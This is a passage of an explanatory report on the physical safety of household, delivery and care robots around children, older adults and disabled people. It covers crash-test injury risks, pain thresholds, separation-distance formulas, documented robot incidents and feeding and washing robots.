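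The 62 g threshold comes from research on young people and has a margin of 29 g either way, so the 30 g recorded at 1.0 m/s is just below the bottom of the range, 33 g.

Nearly all the speed in the simulated collision comes from the child. The robot moves at only 0.15 m/s, so he would hit it almost as hard if he walked head first into it while it was parked.

A similar ambiguity affects the speed limit that Paez-Granados and Billard propose. They recommend keeping the speed at which robot and child approach each other (the "differential speed") below 1.5 m/s. Elsewhere they say the risk of a skull fracture reaches 5% at 1.41 m/s. They call this figure a relative speed in the main text, but in the supplement they treat it as the robot's own speed, with the child and robot meeting at about 3 m/s.

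The crash data support the supplement on skull fractures, because the dummy's head acceleration exceeded 180 g, the level linked with a 5% risk of fracture, only in the 3.1 m/s test. But a designer who let a robot drive at 1.4 m/s on that basis would be accepting collisions at about 3 m/s. At 3.0 m/s, the 60 kg robot's blow to the chest carried a 29% risk of serious injury.

The limit is therefore defensible only as a limit on relative speed, which makes it strict. If a child walks towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, the paper's figure for a regular pace at that age, the robot may drive at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the child runs at 1.5 m/s, the robot must already have stopped.

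### The fall after the blow

Every collision had enough energy to topple the dummy onto the concrete floor, and the fall was often more dangerous than the blow. When the 60 kg robot hit the child dummy's chest at 1.0 m/s, the blow carried a 0.4% risk of serious injury, while the fall carried a 62% risk of serious head injury. That risk was above 50% in seven of the child dummy's 14 falls, compared with one of the adult dummy's three.

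Lower speed did not make the falls gentler. All four falls at 1.0 m/s gave a risk of at least 38%, while a blow to the legs at 3.1 m/s gave 0.3%. In the fast leg impacts, the dummy folded over the robot and hit it several times on the way down, which slowed its fall. Blows to the chest threw the dummy forwards, and HIC15 exceeded 6,000 in those falls at about 3.1 m/s. With so few trials, much of the variation may be due to chance differences in how the dummy landed.

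A dummy cannot step to catch its balance or put out its hands, so the percentages describe what happens if a child falls like a dummy onto concrete. They do not measure how often a nudge would topple a real child, which Paez-Granados and Billard say remains difficult to estimate. Carpet would presumably make such a fall less harmful. Even so, the tests give no reason to think that a limit of 1.5 m/s protects a child from falls.

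### Lighter robots and softer covers

Making a robot lighter does little to protect a child's head. In the simulation, a 20 kg robot produced 94% of the peak acceleration that a 200 kg robot did. This follows from the two-mass model used in the adult calculation, in which force varies with the square root of the reduced mass. A small child's head weighs about 2.7 kg, so the reduced mass is 2.4 kg with the lighter robot and 2.7 kg with the heavier one, and the square root of 2.4/2.7 is 0.94. Paez-Granados and Billard found important gains from reducing the mass only below 10 kg, which is too light for most robots that carry laundry.

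For the chest, the rise in risk from 32% to 51% suggests that mass matters more. But a repeat test with the heavier robot at 3.2 m/s gave a risk of 40%, lower than at 3.1 m/s. If the risk can be ten percentage points lower in a single test at a higher speed, mass may explain only part of the gap.

Soft covers look far more promising. In simulations, replacing the nylon with a rubber called EPDM cut peak acceleration by up to 82% and HIC15 by up to 93%. High-density polyethylene, a softer plastic, reduced injury levels by 29%, while carbon fibre raised them by 15%. The simulation treats the head and the robot as two round bodies with a spring and damper between them. The researchers fitted it to their three head impacts, all with nylon, so the figures for rubber are predictions, although they resemble results for playground surfaces. Padding the robot does not soften an impact with the floor.

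The robot's response to contact may matter too. In their earlier simulation, Paez-Granados and colleagues found that unsafe forces were less likely if the robot braked hard on contact than if it yielded. But they warn that a sudden stop can cause trouble among other pedestrians.

### How far to trust a scaled limit

Injury data on children are scarce, so the risks in the crash tests are based mostly on data from adults. Engineers adjust an adult injury curve for the size, stiffness and strength of a child's body. For the head of the dummy representing a three-year-old, Paez-Granados and Billard use a factor of 0.712. Multiplying the adult limit of 700 by this factor gives 498, almost the same as Euro NCAP's child limit of 500.

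The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of curve. The HIC15 of 549 at 3.1 m/s corresponds to a risk of just over 5% on Euro NCAP's scale. Paez-Granados and Billard report 14%, while the formula printed in their supplement gives about 31% with the same factor. All three figures describe one blow to one dummy, so a safety case should not rest on the exact percentage.

The chest figures are probably too high. The dummy's chest is stiffer than a real child's, and the authors describe their estimates as conservative. The same estimates imply that a child who ran chest first into a wall at 3 m/s would have about a 30% chance of serious injury, and parents would have noticed injuries that frequent, although real children usually slow down or put up their hands. However, the estimates cover broken ribs, and a blow can damage the organs behind a child's ribs without breaking any. HIC15 leaves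 out the twisting of the head, which can also injure the brain. The child dummy had no sensors in its lower legs, and there is no accepted way to convert force there into an injury risk for a child.

Computer models of the body may eventually do better. Car-safety researchers have used medical scans to build detailed models of three-, six- and ten-year-olds, and have simulated cars hitting them at 10 to 40 km/h. The lowest speed, 2.8 m/s, is within the range of the robot tests.

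### The chest calculation for a child

The adult speed formula can also be rerun for a child, as long as the inputs are understood to be guesses. The adult chest had an effective mass of 40 kg out of a body weight of 75 kg, and the same share of a 15 kg child is 8 kg. With the 10 kg robot from the adult example, the reduced mass is 80 divided by 18, or 4.4 kg. Keeping the adult stiffness and the adult force limit then gives

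$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000 \times 4.4}} \approx 0.84 \text{ m/s}$$

The formula therefore lets the robot move a third faster near a small child than near an adult.

The 8 kg mass is not the problem here. With that mass, the model predicts chest forces of 420 N for the 60 kg robot and 434 N for the 133 kg robot at 1.0 m/s, and the crash tests recorded 361 N and 439 N. At 3.1 m/s, the predictions are within 6% of the measurements. This agreement is closer than one would expect from such a crude model, but the comparison tests only the combination of mass and stiffness, and it uses a dummy that is too stiff.

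A light body reduces the force by moving out of the way, but that movement can make a child fall. In the example, at the moment of greatest compression, the adult's chest is moving at 0.13 m/s and the child's at 0.47 m/s, nearly four times as fast. Scaling the mass alone also assumes that a four-year-old's chest can take the same force as a grown man's.

Halving the force limit lowers the speed limit to 0.42 m/s. The factor of one half is an illustration, not based on measurements. Scaling by body size would lower the speed limit further, to 0.36 m/s, for a child one metre tall, who is 0.57 times the height of a 1.75 m adult. If their bodies had the same shape and equally strong tissue, the tolerable force would fall in proportion to cross-section, to about a third, and stiffness would fall in proportion to height.

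| Contact with a 10 kg robot | Force limit | Reduced mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Child's chest, free to recoil, adult force limit | 280 N | 4.4 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| Child's chest, free to recoil, half the force | 140 N | 4.4 kg | 0.42 m/s |
| Child's chest against a wall, brief peak, half the force | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.28 m/s |
| Child's chest against a wall, sustained, half the force | 70 N | 10 kg | 0.14 m/s |
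| Child's face, free to recoil, half the force | 32.5 N | 2.1 kg | 0.08 m/s |

A wall lowers the safety limit by a third for a child and by about a tenth for an adult, because the child's safety depends on being able to move away.

Being trapped against a wall is even more dangerous when the robot's tool has an edge. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports laboratory tests in which ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged tool pressed on a trapped body part. When the body part could move, critical skin injuries appeared only at 5 to 20 times the speed. The paper concludes that a robot must always assume the person is trapped if it can't tell whether they are. That seems right for a home, where a small child can easily end up between a robot and a sofa.

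An arm that had to keep to the face limit of 0.08 m/s whenever it was at the height of a child's head would take over 12 seconds to cross a metre. Few families would accept this while the child was asleep upstairs.

### A child who runs

For an adult at 1.6 m/s and a robot at 1 m/s, the separation distance came to 0.89 m before the allowances for reach and sensor error. Paez-Granados and Billard assume that a child of three to five runs at 1.5 m/s. With that speed the child covers 0.60 m before the robot is still, and the distance comes to

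$$S = 1.5 \times 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.85 \text{ m}$$

This distance is slightly less than the adult's, which should make a designer suspicious. An adult walks at 1.5 m/s without hurrying, and a four-year-old playing chase can surely go faster. If the child ran at an assumed 3 m/s, the distance would rise to 1.45 m. The standard approach speed of 1.6 m/s covers a child who walks or trots, but probably not one who sprints.

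The robot must also see the child at that distance for the formula to work. If the child runs out from behind a sofa half a metre away, a robot with the same reaction time and brakes can stop before he reaches it only if it is driving at 0.55 m/s or less for the 1.5 m/s child, and at 0.19 m/s or less for the 3 m/s child. Driving slowly past places where a child might be hidden would therefore help more than a long detection range across open floor.

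Even then, the child may run into the stationary robot, and at 3 m/s the impact is about as hard as in the worst collisions in Biel.

### Height, gaps and play

In the crash tests, the plate hit the child's head 84 cm above the floor, roughly the height of a kitchen worktop. Under the factory rule of keeping the head out of the working area, the arm therefore could not be used in most of the space where a household needs it.

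A baby on the floor may be too low for the robot to detect. Many mobile robots scan for obstacles with a laser that sweeps a single horizontal plane, and they miss anything entirely below it. A scanner 20 cm above the floor may detect the back of a crawling baby but miss a hand, or a baby lying flat. Depth cameras pointed at the floor remove many of these blind spots. The bumper and wheel guards still have to be safe for fingers, because no sensor detects everything.

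Designers can make a gap between moving parts safe by making it too narrow for a finger to enter, or too wide to crush one. Neither method is reliable for children, because their fingers fit into narrower gaps, and a gap wide enough not to crush a finger may let a small hand reach the mechanism behind it. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots has a clause on hazards due to the robot's shape, but a designer who tests the gaps with an adult-sized probe will miss this hazard to children.

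Children also climb, and a child hanging from a robot's arm is in effect a badly placed load. The same draft has separate clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision. A 40 kg robot whose wheels are 20 cm from its centre line will start to tip if a 15 kg child hangs more than about 73 cm from that line, or at a shorter distance if the child swings. The robot may then fall on the child, and limiting its speed would not prevent this.

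### Two accidents with one model of humanoid

Two accidents in China in 2026 involved children who were close to a performing robot. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), published in the Asia Business Daily, describes the kick that prompted Ulanoff's article. A G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, was demonstrating martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang. A boy of kindergarten age leaned in close, and the robot's spinning kick hit him in the abdomen (Ulanoff reported that it hit his chest). He crouched in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury.

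Accounts of who was in control differ but are compatible. Lim describes such shows as programmed. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot and offered no help afterwards. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". The robot probably performed the kick correctly, and the failure was that nothing kept the boy out of its reach.

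Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 N and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. But 100 N is the weight of a 10 kg object at rest, which is hard to believe as the force of a spinning kick. In the contact model, a foot with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 3 m/s would produce several times that force, even against tissue much softer than the chest. If the figure is right, it is more worrying, because the kick would be far below the adult chest limit of 280 N.

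In March, another G1 had injured a child at a festival in Shanxi Province by swinging its arm during a dance. Contact limits are little use for a robot whose act consists of fast kicks and swings. A barrier a couple of metres from the robot would probably have prevented both accidents.

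## What changes for older people and people with disabilities

Researchers can run pain tests on older adults, so there is more evidence about them than about children. This evidence is relevant to the adult contact limits, which assume that pain begins well before injury. That margin shrinks if a person feels pain later than a healthy worker would, or is injured sooner.

### Pain thresholds in later life

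*The effect of age and gender on pressure pain thresholds* (Petrini, Tomczak Matthiesen and Arendt-Nielsen, 2015) compared 20 adults aged 20 to 34 with 20 aged 65 to 88. The researchers pressed a rubber disk of one square centimetre against each person's index fingers and shoulder muscles, and raised the pressure until the person pushed a button to signal the first pain. The older men felt pain at a lower pressure than the young men did. Among women the difference was too small to be reliable. Older people of both sexes reached the most pain they could bear at a lower pressure than young people of the same sex did.

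The researchers then pressed each person at 1.3 times their own threshold. The older group rated this as less intense and less unpleasant than the young group did, which seems to contradict the first result. Petrini and colleagues suggest that stoicism and caution about reporting pain may explain this. The method may also explain part of it, because the older group's lower thresholds meant they were pressed less hard. If stoicism is the main reason, a care home that relies on residents to complain about a rough robot will hear too few complaints.

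In *Age-associated changes in multimodal pain perception*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the feet of 32 young adults and 30 older ones. Pain from heat began at 43.0 °C in the young group and 45.7 °C in the older group, but pain from pressure began at about the same force in both (164 N in the young group and 160 N in the older). The older participants were 40 to 72, with an average age of 55, so the loss of heat sensitivity at 80 may well be larger.

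Other sources disagree on whether the pressure threshold rises or falls with age. The review *Understanding the nature and mechanism of foot pain* gives a rise of about 15%, whereas Petrini and colleagues found that most earlier pressure studies reported a fall.

Pressure pain thresholds vary much more between individuals than with age. In the Mainz tests behind ISO/TS 15066, pain in the fingertip began at 35 N for the 10th percentile and 102 N for the 90th, according to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. Age had only a small effect, although nobody in the study was over 66. More recently, Waller, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, measured 212 pain-free adults, none older than 70. On this evidence, age alone is a poor reason to raise or lower a limit based on pressure pain, and lost sensation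 and weaker tissue are better reasons.

### When pain gives no warning

These studies describe healthy ageing. Petrini and colleagues excluded people with diabetes and anyone who scored below 28 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking. *Effects of Aging on Pain Tolerance* (Devanne and Trocmet, 2025) excluded people with osteoporosis, diabetes or nerve damage, and people taking blood thinners. These exclusions help isolate the effect of age, but the excluded conditions are common among the people a care robot would serve.

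Neuropathy is nerve damage that can dull or remove feeling, often in the feet first. Diabetes is a common cause. Someone with neuropathy may not notice a robot's wheel resting on their toes. A spinal cord injury can remove all feeling below the injury. If the injury is in the neck or upper back, an unfelt pinch or burn lower down can still cause a sudden, dangerous rise in blood pressure.

People with advanced dementia may feel pain but be unable to report it. Petrini and colleagues note that self-report is the usual way to measure pain, but that people with cognitive impairment often cannot give it. The Magdeburg procedure relies on the participant saying "stop", so it would not work for them.

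Loss of feeling does not by itself make a short impact more harmful. In the adult chest example, the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after the first touch, before anyone could react. Pain matters afterwards, because it makes a person pull away, call for help or look for a wound. For someone with neuropathy but healthy tissue, the limit for brief impacts can stay the same, but the robot needs a separate limit on how long it may press.

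*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) warns that illness can alter pain perception and restrict movement, and concludes that the field still lacks acceptable limits for the forces a robot puts on skin and joints.

### Bones that break sooner

Bone loses much of its strength with age. In laboratory tests that simulated a sideways fall, donated thigh bones from people in their seventies broke at about 3,400 N on average, compared with about 7,200 N for bones from people in their early thirties. Both figures are far above any contact limit for robots, so a robot that keeps to its limits is very unlikely to break a hip by touching it. A fall, however, can load the hip with several thousand newtons.

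Ribs are more exposed to the contact itself. Car-safety engineers have a formula for the risk $p$ of a serious chest injury, based on the compression of the chest $D$ in millimetres and the person's age $A$ in years:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,12.597 \,-\, 0.0586A \,-\, 1.568\,D^{0.4612}}}$$

The American new-car rating programme uses this formula with the age fixed at 35. For a chest compression of 30 mm, the formula gives a risk of about 5% at age 35 and 41% at age 80. In the earlier calculation, a blow at the 280 N limit in ISO/TS 15066 compressed the adult chest by about 11 mm. For that compression, the formula gives a risk of 0.3% at 35 and 4% at 80.

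The formula comes from frontal crashes in which a seat belt loads the chest, usually much harder than a robot would, so the 4% figure is unsuitable for a safety case. The effect of age is more informative. Between ages 35 and 80, the odds of injury at any given compression rise 14-fold. The pressure pain threshold in Zhi and colleagues' study hardly changed with age, so a limit based on pain would miss nearly all of that increase.

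A low robot is more likely to hit a standing adult on the shin. In the crash tests in Biel, the risk of a broken shin for the adult dummy was 7.7%, 14.9% and 33.2% at the three test speeds. The team that ran the tests adds that people over 70 face a higher risk, by a factor of 1.68 for men and 1.89 for women. Simple multiplication gives these results:

| Speed at impact | Adult dummy | Man over 70 | Woman over 70 |
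|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 7.7% | 12.9% | 14.6% |
| 1.5 m/s | 14.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% |
| 3.1 m/s | 33.2% | 55.8% | 62.7% |

The multiplication assumes that the factors hold at every speed, but the factor of 1.89 can't apply to risks above 53%, because the result would be more than 100%. If the factors are odds ratios, the estimated risk for a woman at 3.1 m/s falls from 63% to 48%, while the estimate at 1.0 m/s hardly changes.

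It also assumes that the dummy, which represents an average man, is the right starting point for both sexes. The same team puts the risk for women under 40 at 1.68 times that of young men. If the 1.89 compares older women with younger women, the two factors multiply to about 3.2, and the risk at 3.1 m/s would be 105%, which is impossible. The table is therefore a rough guide at low speeds and unreliable at the highest.

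Finally, the multiplication does not account for differences in the collision itself. An older man who walks at 0.8 m/s, about half the pace assumed in the fastest test, would collide with the same robot at 2.4 m/s instead of 3.1 m/s, which offsets some of the added risk.

### Skin, bleeding and burns

Older skin is thinner and its layers hold together less firmly, so an edge that would only scrape a worker can lift a flap of an older person's skin. The probes in Mainz and Magdeburg pressed or struck the skin straight on, so their results give no limit for a surface that drags across it. Rounded edges and covered seams probably protect better than a lower force limit.

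Blood thinners have little effect on a person's pain threshold or bones, but they make bleeding harder to stop. Even the Mainz tests caused 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, in ten of the 100 participants. DGUV concludes that the pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people, but that the results do not readily transfer to people who are ill. A bruise that would be trivial for a volunteer may grow large in someone on blood thinners. Bleeding inside the skull may cause no symptoms for hours after a fall, so a robot that detects a fall by someone on blood thinners should alert a carer, even if the person feels fine.

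Burns are the clearest case of people feeling pain too late to prevent injury. International guidance on hot surfaces puts the burn threshold at 48 °C for ten minutes of contact. On a scale where 4 out of 10 means pain is just beginning, Zhi and colleagues' young group rated heat at 47 °C as 7.4, and the older group rated it as 4.5. If the older group's pain thresholds follow a bell curve, about one in seven of them would feel no pain at 48 °C in a similar test.

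Devanne and Trocmet had 23 young and 19 older adults hold one hand in a box of air at 70 °C, which warmed the skin to about 44 °C. Pain began equally early in both groups, but the older adults took their hands out after about four and a half minutes on average, and the young adults after more than eight. Healthy older people may therefore notice some kinds of heat later but tolerate lasting heat for less time. Everyone in the experiment could pull their hand away, but a paralysed or sleeping person cannot. Keeping the robot's casing below the burn threshold would protect people whether or not they can pull away, and would hardly restrict the robot's usefulness, because hardly any household task needs a hot casing.

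### Falls after a push that hurts nobody

A robot can keep within every contact limit and still knock someone over. Suppose that it leans on the chest of a standing woman who weighs 60 kg, at a height $h$ of 1.2 m. If she stays rigid, she tips backwards once the push exceeds

$$F = \frac{mgd}{h} = \frac{60 \times 9.8 \times 0.06}{1.2} \approx 29 \text{ N}$$

Here $m$ is her mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $d$ is how far her centre of mass can move back before it passes the edge of her support. The 6 cm used for $d$ is an assumption, but even 10 cm would raise the force only to 49 N, below the sustained push of 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the breastbone. On the Magdeburg curve, the median woman starts to feel pain at about 37 N, so the push calculated for 6 cm could topple her before it hurt.

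A brief knock can topple her too. On the same assumptions, it would take an impulse (force multiplied by time) of about 9 newton-seconds at chest height. The 10 kg arm from the adult example, moving at its permitted 0.63 m/s, delivers between 5 and 10 newton-seconds, depending on how far it bounces back.

When a robot pushes a healthy person, they lean into the push or take a step without thinking. Someone with weak legs or Parkinson's disease may not do either in time. The robot's force sensor cannot distinguish between the two people because the push is the same.

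In an Arizona lawsuit, a woman alleges that a Starship Technologies robot knocked her to the ground in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). If she is right, even a working adult can fall after contact with a small delivery robot.

A robot can cause a fall without touching anyone. A person who turns quickly towards an unexpected noise can lose balance, and a warning tone loud enough for someone who is hard of hearing may startle the person next to them. A robot parked in a corridor can force someone with a walking frame to turn or step backwards, both of which are harder than walking straight ahead. Careful choices about where the robot waits and how it signals its presence can help prevent these falls, which contact limits do not affect.

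### Slow reactions, spasm and missed warnings

Slow reactions matter most when the robot has trapped someone or its design assumes they will move. If a person cannot pull away within half a second and the blow does not push them clear, they need the lower force limit for sustained pressing.

Spasms also violate the assumption that a person's movements are either steady or deliberate. People with cerebral palsy or a spinal cord injury may have sudden muscle contractions, which a touch or a noise can trigger. A leg that kicks out may hit the robot faster than the 1.6 m/s used in the distance formula. If the leg is already touching the robot, a spasm can increase the force even though the robot has not moved. A robot steered by hand might also respond to a spasm as if it were an instruction.

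Warnings depend on senses that the person may not have. In *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026), Starship says its robots make a low hum so that people can hear them. On the advice of sight-loss charities, it also changed their flag from pale yellow to bright orange, with lights. The robots would need to recognise a white cane before greeting its user aloud, but they cannot yet do so reliably. Starship also says that guide dogs do not react to the robots, based on tests with the charity Guide Dogs UK.

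Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, felt her guide dog, Mylo, tense when a delivery robot stopped about a foot from his nose. She hoped the robot would recognise a pedestrian and leave, but it stayed where it was. It could have helped by moving out of the way without waiting for her to respond. A spoken greeting or a flag would not have helped her.

Another approach is to send information to a device the person already uses. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the delivery company Coco shares data on pavement hazards with BlindSquare, an app for blind pedestrians. Users can mark an obstacle as cleared, according to KIRO 7, and the service runs in four American cities. This helps with bins and roadworks, but only for people who have the app, and Coco's robots still have to keep out of everyone else's way.

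### Delivery robots and wheelchair users

The best-documented conflicts between robots and disabled people have happened on pavements. In 2019 a Starship robot in Pittsburgh blocked the only accessible entrance to the pavement while Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was still in the road with traffic approaching. The Spoon reported that the University of Pittsburgh paused its delivery programme after this incident and an earlier complaint from Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user. Grishman told TribLive that she once waited through three traffic light changes behind a robot idling in a dropped kerb, which a person on foot could have stepped around.

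Starship replied that it worked with community organisations, including disabled people, but did not tell TribLive how many complaints it had received about access. In a 2026 statement, the company said its robots now recognise wheelchairs and behave more cautiously near them. If a robot meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, a human operator takes over and reverses the robot. This addresses what happened in Pittsburgh, provided the robot recognises the wheelchair and the operator responds quickly.

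A collision in West Hollywood in September 2025 shows how a safety function can create a hazard. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter and then stopped in front of him. He ran into it, and said the scooter had malfunctioned ever since. Serve said its system for predicting pedestrians' movements and giving way had instead made the robot obstruct him. The robot came to a full stop because that is its "fail-safe state" when it senses a pedestrian close by. Serve expressed regret and promised improvements.

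According to KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney also told the media company Storyful that the robot had backed into him, but Serve denies this. On either account, the robot's full stop protected Chaney only from being hit by it while it was moving. A scooter at 1.6 m/s needs about 2.5 m to stop if its rider takes a second to react and then brakes at an assumed 1.5 m/s². The adult example gave a separation distance of 0.89 m before the extra allowances, so a robot could obey the formula and still stop too close for the scooter to avoid it.

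No contact standard would count the damage to the scooter as an injury, though it can leave the owner unable to go out. A wheelchair, cane or walking frame works as part of the user's body. A robot that catches the tip of a cane can pull over the person holding it without touching them, and a push on a wheelchair moves the person in it. Distance constraints should therefore be measured from the outer edge of the mobility aid, and a guide dog needs the same clearance.

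Some pavements may be too narrow for any such rule. A wheelchair 65 cm wide and a robot 55 cm wide take up 1.2 m side by side, with no gap between them. David Rodriguez, co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com, told KIRO 7 that robots should stay off a pavement where they cannot pass a wheelchair. Operators could check pavement widths on a map in advance, without having to recognise anyone.

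Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the British walking charity Living Streets wants delivery robots banned across the UK, as they arrive in London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham. In a statement published by Living Streets, Navi Sunnia of the disability group Transport for All warns that the robots are a barrier that can "move into your path" and "stop without warning".

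The case against a ban is that disabled people use the deliveries too. Starship says 25% of its regular UK customers are disabled or live with someone who is. About a quarter of people in the UK are disabled, not counting those who live with them, so the figure does not suggest that disabled people use the service more than others. Keeping robots off narrow pavements and dropped kerbs would remove the worst obstructions and leave most of the service in place.

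### People who need no stricter contact limit

Many older and disabled people can safely share a room with a robot that follows the ordinary adult contact limits. Deafness does not weaken bones or skin, so a deaf man of 30 needs only a warning he can see. A blind woman needs a warning she can hear or feel, and a robot that takes a predictable route. The ordinary limits may also suit some of the healthy older people, aged up to 88, whom Petrini and colleagues recruited at recreation centres.

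Needs can also change from day to day. Soap Central reports that Chaney, who uses crutches for short distances, told a television station he would have fallen if he had been on them that day. He needs a robot to leave him room to brake when he is on the scooter and never to bump him when he is on crutches. His diagnosis is the same in both cases, so a constraint profile based on it would be wrong on some days.

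Designers without better data may apply one discount to everybody. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) does this for a robot that touches and washes a person lying in bed. It multiplies the Magdeburg pain limits by 0.35 for every body region, a cautious choice that is not based on measurements of care recipients. In the speed formula, the same discount would cut the permitted speed by 65%. This would slow the robot needlessly around the deaf man. The discount might still not protect a frail woman who is standing, because 35% of the 80 N limit at the breastbone is 28 N, almost exactly the push that would tip her over.

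## Robots that must touch the person they help

The contact limits described so far are meant to prevent or soften accidental touches. But a robot that feeds, washes, dresses or lifts someone has to touch them. The contact may last for minutes, and is sometimes on the face, where factory rules forbid it.

A robot that only avoids people may halt or withdraw so often that it is no use to them, as Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They want robots to keep the risk within bounds that suit the task and the person, before, during and after contact. For force, they define a safety margin

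$$\rho = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}}$$

where $F$ is the contact force and $F_{\max}$ is the most that this person can safely take in this situation. The margin is 1 without contact, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. Because people move unpredictably, the robot should make a pessimistic estimate of the lowest margin an action will produce, and act only if even that estimate is positive. Otherwise it should switch to a fallback that its designers have defined in advance.

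The scheme is sensible, but it needs a value of $F_{\max}$ for each care recipient (the person the robot is helping), and nobody has measured most of these values. It also needs a safe fallback, because stopping, which is usually safe enough for a robot that carries laundry, can injure someone who has a fork in their mouth or is halfway out of bed.

### Food placed inside the mouth

Many feeding robots hold the food a few centimetres from the lips and wait for the person to lean forward. This keeps the fork out of the mouth, but it excludes people who cannot lean. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm that places food inside the mouth. Nine of their 13 care recipients could not have used a robot that stops outside the mouth.

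The fork touches the lips, teeth and tongue, and a sensor behind it measures the force. The force can rise because the fork has bumped the lip, or because the person is using their tongue to move the food to where they can chew it, is having a spasm, or has taken a bite. The robot collects force readings and camera images for 100 milliseconds after the first touch, then classifies the contact as one of these four events. If it detects a tongue movement or a spasm, it keeps the contact force as low as it can, so that the fork follows the mouth. If it detects a bite, it moves the fork out of the mouth.

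How a feeding robot should respond to a spasm depends on where the fork is. If the person's head jerks forward while the fork is approaching, the robot must pull back quickly. Once the fork is in the mouth, the robot must move it with the head to avoid injuring the person.

The researchers compared possible robot responses to spasms using 14 volunteers aged 21 to 27. The volunteers had no mobility limitations, but an occupational therapist had trained them to imitate a person with spasms. They were least satisfied with a robot that withdrew at any contact. A robot that ignored the spasm and kept moving toward its target produced a significantly higher peak force than robots that yielded.

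In this comparison, the researchers told the robot which kind of contact was occurring, so the volunteers rated a robot that never misread them. A robot relying on recognition software sometimes would. When the researchers later ran the software on the recordings, it scored 0.72, where 1 means no missed or false detections. Extra training on about ten examples of each contact type from each person raised the score to 0.77. The worst error would probably be mistaking a spasm for a bite, because the robot would then try to pull the fork out while the jaw was moving.

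The software is also too slow to be the only protection. The cameras update the position of the mouth only five to ten times a second, and a head moving at an assumed 0.3 m/s travels 3 to 6 cm between updates. The arm or the fork therefore has to give way before the software detects the movement.

The 13 care recipients, who had conditions such as multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy, generally found the system safe and comfortable. Three had spasms. One found the robot too fast and another too slow. Among the four who could lean forward, one preferred feeding inside the mouth because it needed no neck movement, while another preferred to take the food herself. Eleven participants in an earlier study, *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), rated a robot that reacted to force as safer and more comfortable than other robots that fed them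 inside the mouth. But the care recipients in the newer study were all under 50 and tried only short runs of bites, so the results may not apply to an 82-year-old with dementia.

### Six meals at home

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot used in the homes of two disabled people, who also co-authored the paper. Over five days, the robot gave each of them three meals. It could also offer a drink through a straw and hold a cloth for wiping the mouth.

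By default, this feeding robot stops outside the mouth and goes inside only if the user asks it to. It checks that any head it detects is within a zone fitted to the user's range of movement, so that it doesn't try to feed a carer standing behind them. The default fork is soft silicone, and its holder has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the tip in the mouth. This protects the user even if the software fails. But someone who cannot raise a hand may be unable to remove the loose tip, so a carer should stay within reach.

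Users can change the robot's behaviour by making requests in ordinary language, which a large language model translates into new settings. The model can choose only from permitted values, such as low, medium or high speed, and the only steps it can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retraction. The robot may retract only from positions that the researchers have tested, a sensible precaution because an arm can hit someone as it pulls back.

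The user and the experimenter each had an emergency stop button. The robot took ten seconds without a response as consent to pick up the next bite, but it waited for the user to open their mouth before bringing the food close. It is reasonable to require a clear signal only at the second stage, because unwanted food does no harm while it is over the plate.

An open mouth can be an unreliable signal, though. One of the two users created a longer open-mouth gesture for social meals because talking would have triggered the standard one. In *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of wearable sensors for timing bites, one participant complained that the robot could not detect their open mouth and expected the problem to be much worse for people who look unlike those in the training data. A feeding robot therefore needs a stop signal that each user can make reliably, including during a spasm or with a full mouth.

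Both home users felt they had more control over their meals than with a human caregiver, and the researchers rarely had to intervene. Six meals with two people who helped design the robot show that the approach can work at home, but they are far too few to estimate how often the robot would injure someone.

### Washing and dressing

A washcloth dragged across the skin produces shear, a force along the surface that stretches the skin. Shear is roughly the pressing force multiplied by a friction coefficient. According to Bessler and colleagues, damp skin has more friction than dry skin, and wet skin has less. A robot that washes someone gently may therefore pull too hard on their skin when it dries them with the same pressure.

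*Delivery of pleasant stroke touch via robot in older adults* (Ishikura, Sato and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to washing. A robot stroked the backs of 30 healthy men, aged 72 on average, with a soft silicone hand warmed to 35 °C. The target force was 3 N, about the weight of a 300-gram object. The men found strokes at 8.5 cm/s more pleasant than strokes at 2.6 cm/s. In half of the trials a hidden person did the stroking, and the men rated those strokes as more pleasant than the robot's, although they believed the robot had made all of them. The stroking lasted only 20 seconds at a time, and the men were clothed and dry, so the experiment does not show that a robot can wash bare skin safely.

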